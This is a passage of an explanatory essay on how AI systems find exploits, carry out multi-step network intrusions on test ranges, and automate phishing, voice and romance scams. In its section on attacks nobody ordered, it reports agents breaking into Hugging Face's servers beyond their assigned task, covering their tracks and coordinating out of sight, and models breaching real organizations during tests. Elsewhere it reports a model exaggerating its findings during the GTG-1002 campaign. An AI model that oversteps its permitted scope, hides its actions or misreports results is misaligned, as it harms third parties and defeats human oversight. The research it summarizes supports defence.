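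Maintainers had confirmed only some of the 948 flaws when the scan and analysis ended after ten days. They had patched 61 and were preparing patches for another 43, while 299 more were under public discussion. OpenAI says 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The other 360 are not discoveries, but they are some evidence that the model finds real flaws, since it is unlikely to have invented flaws that other people had already found.

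To use any of the 948 exploits, an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine as an ordinary user, so none of them would by itself let a stranger into the bank's server from the internet. But an intruder who had stolen one junior employee's password could use such an exploit to take over the whole machine. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI's advice to treat any account on an unpatched machine as equivalent to root access if the attacker has enough resources. GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models also wrote exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression format. That flaw could let an attacker run code remotely in affected applications without already having access to the machine.

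### What ExploitGym measures

A benchmark called ExploitGym tests only the ability to exploit flaws. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and in the Linux kernel. Each task gives the model an input that triggers the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find it. The model succeeds if it turns this input into an exploit that runs code of its choice on the target. In the first tests, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

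OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a test the company ran itself, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The test uses past vulnerabilities, so maintainers don't need to confirm the flaws, but a model may have read about some of them in training.

Scores from different months aren't comparable. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, higher than its successor's score in November. Yet OpenAI says the successor is better at ExploitGym, so presumably OpenAI changed the conditions, such as the protections on the target or the time allowed. Comparing 48.5% with 32.1% is more informative because both scores come from the same report.

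### Whether to believe the counts

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell the models. OpenAI published its Linux report the day before it launched GPT-6 Cyber, which the report called only an "upcoming" model. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads like "guerilla marketing" but that nobody should ignore the results.

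OpenAI also estimates that its 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, based on the $20,000 or $70,000 that hacking contests have paid for one. The estimate is unrealistic because contests pay so much for such exploits due to their rarity, and nobody has offered to buy 948 of them at that price.

The people who receive the reports raise a more serious objection, that low-priority fixes are overwhelming them. The number of catalogued vulnerabilities that developers fix in each Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, mainly because people are searching the code with AI. TechSpot writes that the vast majority are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. Some reports describe flaws that don't exist. "We are completely overwhelmed," wrote the Linux maintainer Jakub Kicinski, according to *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities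 per release* in Tom's Hardware. He estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of the 648 networking changes in one cycle, and that these were low-priority fixes and clean-ups.

These complaints are fair, but they apply mostly to people who send a model's output to maintainers without checking it. An exploit that gives an ordinary user root access can't be a hallucination if it works when someone reruns it. OpenAI's count of 948 also excludes most trivial flaws, since each flaw counted had to lead to root access on a common desktop system. The company says its researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) promises the same kind of review for other open-source projects.

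The maintainers use AI too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, has found bugs with AI-assisted fuzzing on his own machines, and his colleagues use frontier models to filter out bad reports. On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, passed on word that fixes were arriving faster than new reports. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes him as saying this "sounds lovely if true".

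Some evidence also comes from outside the companies that make the models. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and concluded that the model could find and exploit serious unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems. In the same evaluation, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved only 19 of the 197 challenges in one test suite. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, reports that a model in its laboratory found two unknown flaws in software for managing a power plant's safety relays.

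The exact totals are tentative until outsiders have checked more of the flaws, but the ability is real. The results strongly support the modest technical thesis, that AI could break into many of the systems we rely on. They are much weaker evidence for the ambitious thesis, because an attacker who can find plenty of flaws in Linux's 40 million lines of code may still be unable to find one in a small program whose authors checked every line.

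### Keys that leak through time and power

Even a program with no bugs can leak its secret key through physical effects such as how long it takes to run or how much power it uses. Security engineers call these side channels.

Suppose a door lock checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. A guess that starts with the correct digit takes slightly longer to fail. A thief with a precise clock can try all ten first digits, keep the slowest, and move on to the next digit. He needs at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. The lock gives the right answer every time, so a tester who looked only at its answers would find nothing wrong. The fix is to make the lock check all four digits every time, even after a wrong one.

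Power use can reveal a key in a similar way, because a chip needs slightly different amounts of power to process different values. AES-128 has a key of 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values, and its early steps process the bytes separately. The attacker guesses one byte, predicts how the chip's power use would vary if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with recordings, called traces. Repeating this for every byte takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. The differences in power are tiny and the traces are noisy, so the attacker may need a great many traces. Designers make the attack harder by masking, which mixes random values into the calculation.

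Machine learning helps attackers deal with the noise in the traces. The attacker records traces from a similar device whose key he knows and trains a neural network to recognize the patterns that go with each value. The network can find patterns that nobody knew to look for. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reviews experiments in which such networks recovered an AES key from a single trace of a protected device, while older statistical methods needed millions. In another experiment, a network trained on one device attacked others with over 99.9% accuracy and about a tenth of the traces. Networks have also defeated a type of masking designed to resist power analysis.

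The new post-quantum standards have the same problem. A published attack on Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, uses a single power trace of a device generating keys. It doesn't depend on any weakness in the underlying lattice problem.

These networks are specialized tools, like the one Gohr trained on Speck. The attacker also needs physical measurements, and for power analysis he usually needs the device in hand. In one laboratory experiment, researchers extracted a key from electromagnetic signals at a distance of 25 metres, but Mothukuri and Parizi warn that real surroundings add noise. A remote attacker can sometimes measure how long the bank's server takes to reply, but not how much power its processor uses.

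A superintelligence could presumably extract more from a noisy recording than any present network, but only if the recording contains information about the key. If a program takes exactly the same time for every key, its timing reveals nothing about the key, for the same reason that the ciphertext of a one-time pad reveals nothing about the message. Programmers can come close to making the timing constant. Preventing leaks through power use is harder, because a chip has to use some power, and engineers can reduce what this reveals but can't show that it reveals nothing.

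## AI systems that carry out whole intrusions

An exploit gets an attacker past one obstacle, but stealing the records of Ana's bank requires getting past several. Security engineers describe such an intrusion as a chain of stages.

In the first stage, reconnaissance, the thief learns which of the bank's machines he can reach from the internet and what software they run. He then enters through one of them, perhaps with a stolen password. The account he gets can usually do very little, so he looks for a way to gain more privileges. He then moves to other machines until he reaches the one that holds the records, and copies them. He may have to repeat the middle stages several times, because each machine has its own accounts and restrictions.

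AI systems could perform single steps of an intrusion before they could complete the whole chain. In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box held a contest in which AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy, one-step challenges, doing about as well as 403 human teams. On the final, multi-step challenges, the human teams did far better, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

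### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing all 32 is 0.95^32, or about 19%. To have an even chance of completing the intrusion, the attacker would need an almost 98% chance of success at each step.

This assumes that one failure ends the attempt, but an attacker who notices a failure can often try again. If he notices every failure and gets one more try at each step, a step fails only when both tries do, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The whole chain succeeds 92% of the time. If he notices only half of his failures, it succeeds 43% of the time. An attacker who succeeds at 99% of the steps but can't repair any failures finishes 72% of the time. Over a long chain, noticing and repairing mistakes can matter more than a higher success rate at each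 step.

An attacker's mistakes are harder to notice in a network than in a single program. A failed exploit is usually obvious at once, but an attacker who overlooks a machine during reconnaissance gets no warning. One who records a password incorrectly may not find out until ten steps later, and could easily attribute the failure to something else.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The systems completed a fair share of the tasks, including some that required breaking into a network and taking over machines inside it. But they often missed less obvious ways in, and a system that succeeded in one run might fail in the next. They also failed at chains of steps after the initial break-in and set off honeypots, decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch. If people are monitoring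 the network, touching a honeypot could end the attempt, even if the attacker is good at recovering from other mistakes.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The best public measurements of whole intrusions come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges, or simulated networks for testing attacks safely. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

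According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the best model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its counterpart 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model had completed the whole chain. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the chain.

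Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single skill. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The gap between 73% on the puzzles and 30% on the range is consistent with long chains being harder than single steps, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. If all 32 steps were equally hard, doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% would require raising the reliability of each step only from 96.3% to 98.4%. Small improvements in reliability can therefore look like sudden jumps in what a model can do. (With only ten attempts each, some of the difference may also be luck.)

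The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The earlier version failed in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its ability to handle the industrial equipment was never tested. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* counts only seven steps in Cooling Tower. The newer version completed a 32-step attack twice as often, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

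Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network in important ways. The model starts with access to the network, so the ranges don't test whether it can break in. No defenders are present, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The alarms matter because in March the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on security, had described attacks by current models as noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

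### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does valuable commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the network's defences. The company manages its office, administrative and research accounts in three separate systems. Its administrators work from a dedicated machine, it signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and it runs software that looks for malicious activity on individual computers.

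AISI had planted a route to the goal in The Last Ones, but it didn't plant one here. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave them no guidance beyond the objective, which was to obtain the hash of an administrator's password and with it control of the research systems.

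AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

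GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

The models treated the task as research, forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had never seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. A model that works this way can fix many of its mistakes, which may explain why the two Astra models succeeded so consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as good at single steps. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 94% on short simulated network attacks, compared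 with 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might still fail sometimes, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The runs are also weak evidence of how many other networks Astra could take over.

### How much Zero Energy shows

Two features of the test made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have, which is appropriate when testing capability. The range's computers had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. The test therefore provides no evidence that the models could avoid detection by a competent team. In Irregular's separate tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model's large improvement elsewhere didn't extend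 to evasion.

AISI had also turned off some ordinary Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which is meant to keep login secrets from intruders, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected servers without first taking over an outward-facing machine. They still had no login details, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that they started "from a position of assumed compromise". Like the earlier ranges, Zero Energy therefore mostly tests what a model can do after it gets in. AISI plans to fix the router and test models from both inside and outside the network.

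The simulated network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones, with none of the cloud services that most companies depend on. This could make an attack easier, but it could also make it harder, because the network had no forgotten old machines or employees to deceive, which are very useful to real intruders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

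AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Bigger budgets, better scaffolding or a human guide might improve the results. The description is reasonable for attacks on this network, but the models might do much worse against one with a good security team. Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, and he urged organizations to review their risk assessments.

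AISI calls Zero Energy "hardened", while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both can be true if Irregular's targets were better protected. The meaning of "hardened" matters because OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from start to finish when given only a general goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI has rated both Astra models Critical. Zero Energy supports that rating, although nobody was defending the target.

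### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using shorter tasks that each require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a self-contained system. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become nearly six times longer in a year.

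Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, progress from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken until about August 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing every task that AISI estimated would take eight hours or more. AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend.

The estimates are rough. Only six tasks are that long, and AISI has timed human experts on little more than a third of the set, so the other times are guesses by specialists. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure for them. The ranges have a similar problem. AISI took five months to build Zero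 Energy, and the first models to try it in earnest solved it.

### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first widely discussed case outside the laboratory. It said that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes works for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at only four to six points in each campaign.

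Outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as this suggests. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account, and it didn't explain how it had measured the model's share of the work. It also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A few human decisions can make a great difference if they prevent the model's mistakes. In the 32-step example, a model whose human supervisor caught every mistake would finish far more often than one working alone, even if the supervisor did only a small part of the work. GTG-1002 is good evidence that spies were using AI for much of the hacking, but weak evidence that the AI could have run the campaign by itself.

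By late 2026, similar tools were available to people without state backing. Google's threat-intelligence team warned of attackers using systems such as ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI, in which one AI agent plans the attack and divides the work among others. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes one such system Google found, "exploit_agent", whose operator wanted to attack French media, entertainment and education websites. The system compared the sites' code before and after an update to look for weaknesses, then wrote exploits and used them without asking for approval. This was misuse, because the operator chose the targets, but he left the individual attacks to the system.

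The state-backed groups in Google's findings used AI more narrowly. An Iranian group used language models, including Google's Gemini, for reconnaissance and deceiving people. Hackers backed by China used an AI model's systems to store malicious files and move stolen documents. Google also counted over 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from about eight a month a year earlier, but the increase alone doesn't show that AI found them.

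ARTEX is probably the best documented of these tools. Its makers presented it as a way for organizations to test their own security. The FBI says attackers have used it around the world since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*. After reports of misuse, the original code disappeared from the internet in October, but copies are still available.

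The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and later confirmed that it was "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) notes that the Commission didn't name the tool or the attackers. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX. At the time of the announcement, the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

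Two more governments reported attacks in the last week of November. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, took some services offline but continued payments, and found no evidence that anyone's personal details had been compromised (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Two days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, this was not a completed forensic finding, and the government hasn't said which tools it means.

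On 25 November, Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system, and the government again suspected AI-enabled tools. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada didn't link the breach to the British or European attacks. Prime Minister Mark Carney later confirmed "some data compromise", according to Gulf News' *AI-assisted hackers target Canadian government, compromising data*.

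None of the three governments has said how much of the attack the AI carried out. News reports could use "AI-assisted" both for an attack in which AI only scanned for weak points and for one in which it ran the whole intrusion. The NCSC, which has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, says that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't do. According to IBTimes UK, it thinks the tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks. This fits the modest technical thesis. Nobody has yet found these attackers doing what the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

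Criminals may soon have the hacking abilities of the most capable models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and expects them to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark, but no one had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to SlashGear, the agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's servers and tried to cover their tracks.

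*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. It also found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test, although SlashGear says that they wanted the answers.

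Either way, the attack fits Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. The agents didn't need any hostility towards Hugging Face, only a score to pursue.

The case still isn't a clean test of what AI systems do unasked, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack a different target, so they were already looking for weaknesses and writing exploits. An agent that broke into another company's servers while reconciling a bank's accounts would be stronger evidence that models tend to attack without being told to. But the case does show that an instruction to attack one target doesn't reliably keep a model away from others. The attack also didn't require a model as capable as the ones that solved Zero Energy, since OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing a dangerous product without proper oversight.

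Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July. Three of its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the incidents at the two companies a "serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose" (UKTN, *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models*, 2026).

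A model in a badly configured test may attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise. The company would suffer the same break-in if the model had deliberately gone beyond the test, but the remedy would be different.

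## Deceiving people to get past security

The fictional company in Zero Energy had no employees for the models to trick. At a real company, a model could try to trick employees such as the help desk clerk who can reset Ana's password.

### One act by someone with access

Social engineering means getting past security by deceiving a person who has access. It is narrower than persuasion, which includes any way of changing what someone believes or does, fair or not. A politician who wants Ana's vote may need months to change her opinions, and she may be right to agree with him, but a thief who wants her login code only needs her to believe for a minute that he works for her bank.

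Phishing is the most common form of this deception. In spear phishing, the attacker writes a message for one particular person. In voice phishing, or vishing, the attacker phones the target. Callers can now use software to imitate the voice of someone the target knows, or that person's face on a video call. In a long confidence scheme, the fraudster spends weeks earning the target's trust before asking for anything.

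*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing at work, argues against calling users "the weakest link". Whether people fall for a message often depends on their workload, time pressure and the habits of their workplace. A clerk with three minutes for each call will check less than one with ten.

### What AI changes

Scammers could always deceive people, but they had to choose between reaching many people and being convincing. They could send one generic email to a million addresses, or study one person and write something she would believe.

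Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), a team that included Schneier, built a tool that removes much of this trade-off, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Given a name and a few facts, the tool searched the web, wrote a profile of the person's interests, recent work and colleagues, and composed an email to match. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The tool did this work for about four cents per person, while the researchers needed about 34 minutes per person when they did it by hand for four people.

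AI also lets fraudsters write fluently in languages they do not speak, so clumsy wording no longer gives them away. A model can hold a conversation by text or telephone, and one criminal can run many at once.

### Why small targets become worth attacking

A thief's expected profit from one target is

p × q × m − c

where p is the chance that the target clicks on the link, q is the chance that a click leads to money, m is the amount he would get, and c is the cost of the attempt. Heiding and colleagues use a model of this kind.

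Suppose a thief could earn $6 an hour doing something else. He spends half an hour on each email he writes himself, so each one costs him $3, and 25% of recipients click. An AI-written email costs five cents, and only 10% click. In both cases, 2% of clicks earn him money. These numbers are illustrative.

| Target | Amount at stake | Expected profit, thief writes | Expected profit, AI writes |
|---|---|---|---|
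| Ana | $200 | −$2.00 | $0.35 |
| A company's finance clerk | $50,000 | $247.00 | $99.95 |

The thief would make more by writing to the finance clerk himself, because his emails are more convincing and his time costs little compared with what he might steal. But he would lose money by writing to Ana. The AI's email is less than half as convincing as his but still makes a profit on her, and a million people like her would bring in $350,000. In this example, a target has to be worth more than $600 to justify the thief's time, but only more than $25 to justify the AI's email. People who were not worth a swindler's time have therefore lost some of their protection, even if AI never becomes better than he is at deceiving them.

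The least certain number is q. Heiding and colleagues had no good estimate of it for crime, so they used the rate at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into sales, a median of 2.35%. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into cash, so they probably overestimated the profits. Including the cost of developing the tool, they calculated that a criminal in a low-wage country would break even after about 2,900 targets if q is high and 54,000 if it is low. Both numbers are small for someone who sends millions of emails. Heiding and colleagues add that the large profits may not last, since people and companies will adapt.

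### What happens when researchers send the emails

The 2024 study also tested the emails on 101 people, mostly from universities, who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. In the control group, which received ordinary spam, 12% clicked on the link. Human experts and the fully automated tool each got 54% to click, and the tool with a person checking its work got 56%.

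Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI's emails could easily have been 40% or 70%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, advertising research jobs, while the AI tailored every message. The study therefore didn't compare the AI with a person who had researched each target.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails written by people and by AI, using about 7,700 people at one university as part of its phishing-awareness training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, with little difference between those written by people and those written by a model. It was 10.0% for emails personalized by AI, which cost about three cents each, and 24.2% for emails personalized by hand.

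Humans who researched their targets did more than twice as well as the AI. However, the AI started with only each person's email address, and the team ran open models on its own machines, as a criminal who wanted secrecy might. A frontier model would probably do better. Personalization worked best on people who had a low to medium amount of public information about them. This may be because each added detail gives the model another chance to make a mistake, and *Engineered Persuasion* notes that a wrong or unusual detail can expose a message as fake.

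Click rates also depend heavily on the story in the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which the average message got 13.3% to click, but a message threatening their course registration got 37.3%. A higher click rate in one study than in another is therefore weak evidence that the AI has improved.

Older people lose the most money to online fraud, so Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). Each volunteer received one to three emails, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. The study shows that AI can fool some older people, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI fools more of them than ordinary fraudsters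 do. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

These twelve people had only opened a web page, though Heiding and Lermen describe them as "compromised". In a real attack, Ana would usually still have to enter her password or approve a payment, and she might become suspicious or her bank might step in. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

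The 54% click rate in the 2024 study could also understate how often people click when they read the email, because some participants may never have seen it. Only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week.

### Whether software can catch them

Heiding and colleagues also asked AI models to spot phishing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 genuine ones. That is a good result for a model from 2024, but 18 emails are too few to measure its false alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18, and it would flag seven or eight emails a day for someone who gets 50 genuine ones daily.

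Attackers can run the same models and rewrite an email until the filter accepts it. Any filter is also limited in what it can learn from the text, because a fraudulent message can be identical in form to an honest one, as Heiding and Lermen point out. An invitation to apply for a research job, for example, is phishing only if the sender is lying. Recipients can avoid this problem by checking who sent the message, for instance by calling their bank back on a known number.

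Letting a badly configured AI agent handle email may be less safe than leaving it to people. According to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), people fall for roughly 9% to 20% of controlled phishing simulations, while AI agents that handle email can fail more than 97% of the time if someone has chosen their instructions to make them fail. That is a worst case, but companies should test an agent before letting it handle their mail.

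People can't rely on their sense that something looks wrong. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated AI-written spear phishing as less suspicious than real phishing emails and, on average, even less suspicious than harmless emails.

### Voices and telephone calls

Cloned voices are also hard to recognize as fake. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) summarizes a 2024 experiment in which listeners identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. They judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used recordings of scam calls, listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. That is worse than guessing, so the cues they relied on seem to have misled them.

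The caller has to respond to what the target says as well as have a convincing voice. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system built from commercial services. One program turns the target's speech into text, a language model given a character and a goal composes a reply, and another program speaks it. The main difficulty was speed, since a long pause would reveal that the caller was a machine.

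The team recruited 240 people to play employees who knew some of an invented company's secrets. ViKing called them, and 52% gave away sensitive information. Among those who had received no warning, 77% did. The researchers gave other groups increasingly explicit warnings about such calls, and the figure fell to 33% in the group with the strongest warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

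The secrets were fictional and the participants had nothing to lose, so real employees might be more careful. But the team used GPT-4-Turbo, which is now badly out of date. The effect of the warnings is probably the most useful result. A few sentences of advice cut the success rate by more than half, but a third of the people who had just heard the strongest warning still gave the information away.

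### Scams that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal makes contact, for example with a "wrong number" text, becomes the victim's friend or sweetheart over weeks of messages, and then steers them to a fake investment website that shows them imaginary profits. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them forced by traffickers to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and chat with them, mostly from scripts. A language model could plausibly do that work.

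Researchers had 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that made small typing mistakes, waited before answering and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and four (18%) when the human did. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

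The study shows that an AI can pass as a person for a week and be better company than a trained amateur. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) goes too far in describing it as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. The human partners worked at a university, had six hours of training and, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, lacked the experience and desperation of real scammers. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

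The criminals have already partly adopted AI. All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Short video calls with a swapped face were routine. But none of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff took the money themselves in the final stage, and trafficked workers still cost less than a model. Forced labour had already made c in the formula very small. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds.

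Filters that look for harmful content detected none of these conversations because each message was friendly, and a filter that blocked friendly messages would be useless.

### How much of the money involves AI

In the best-known deepfake fraud, in early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. The employee had doubted the email that first mentioned the payments, but was convinced by the familiar faces on the call. Fraud using imitated voices is older. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* mentions an energy company that lost €220,000 in 2019 to a caller who sounded like its chief executive.

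Single cases don't show how common this is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first edition to count AI-related fraud separately. The FBI received about a million complaints of internet crime for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. That is 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

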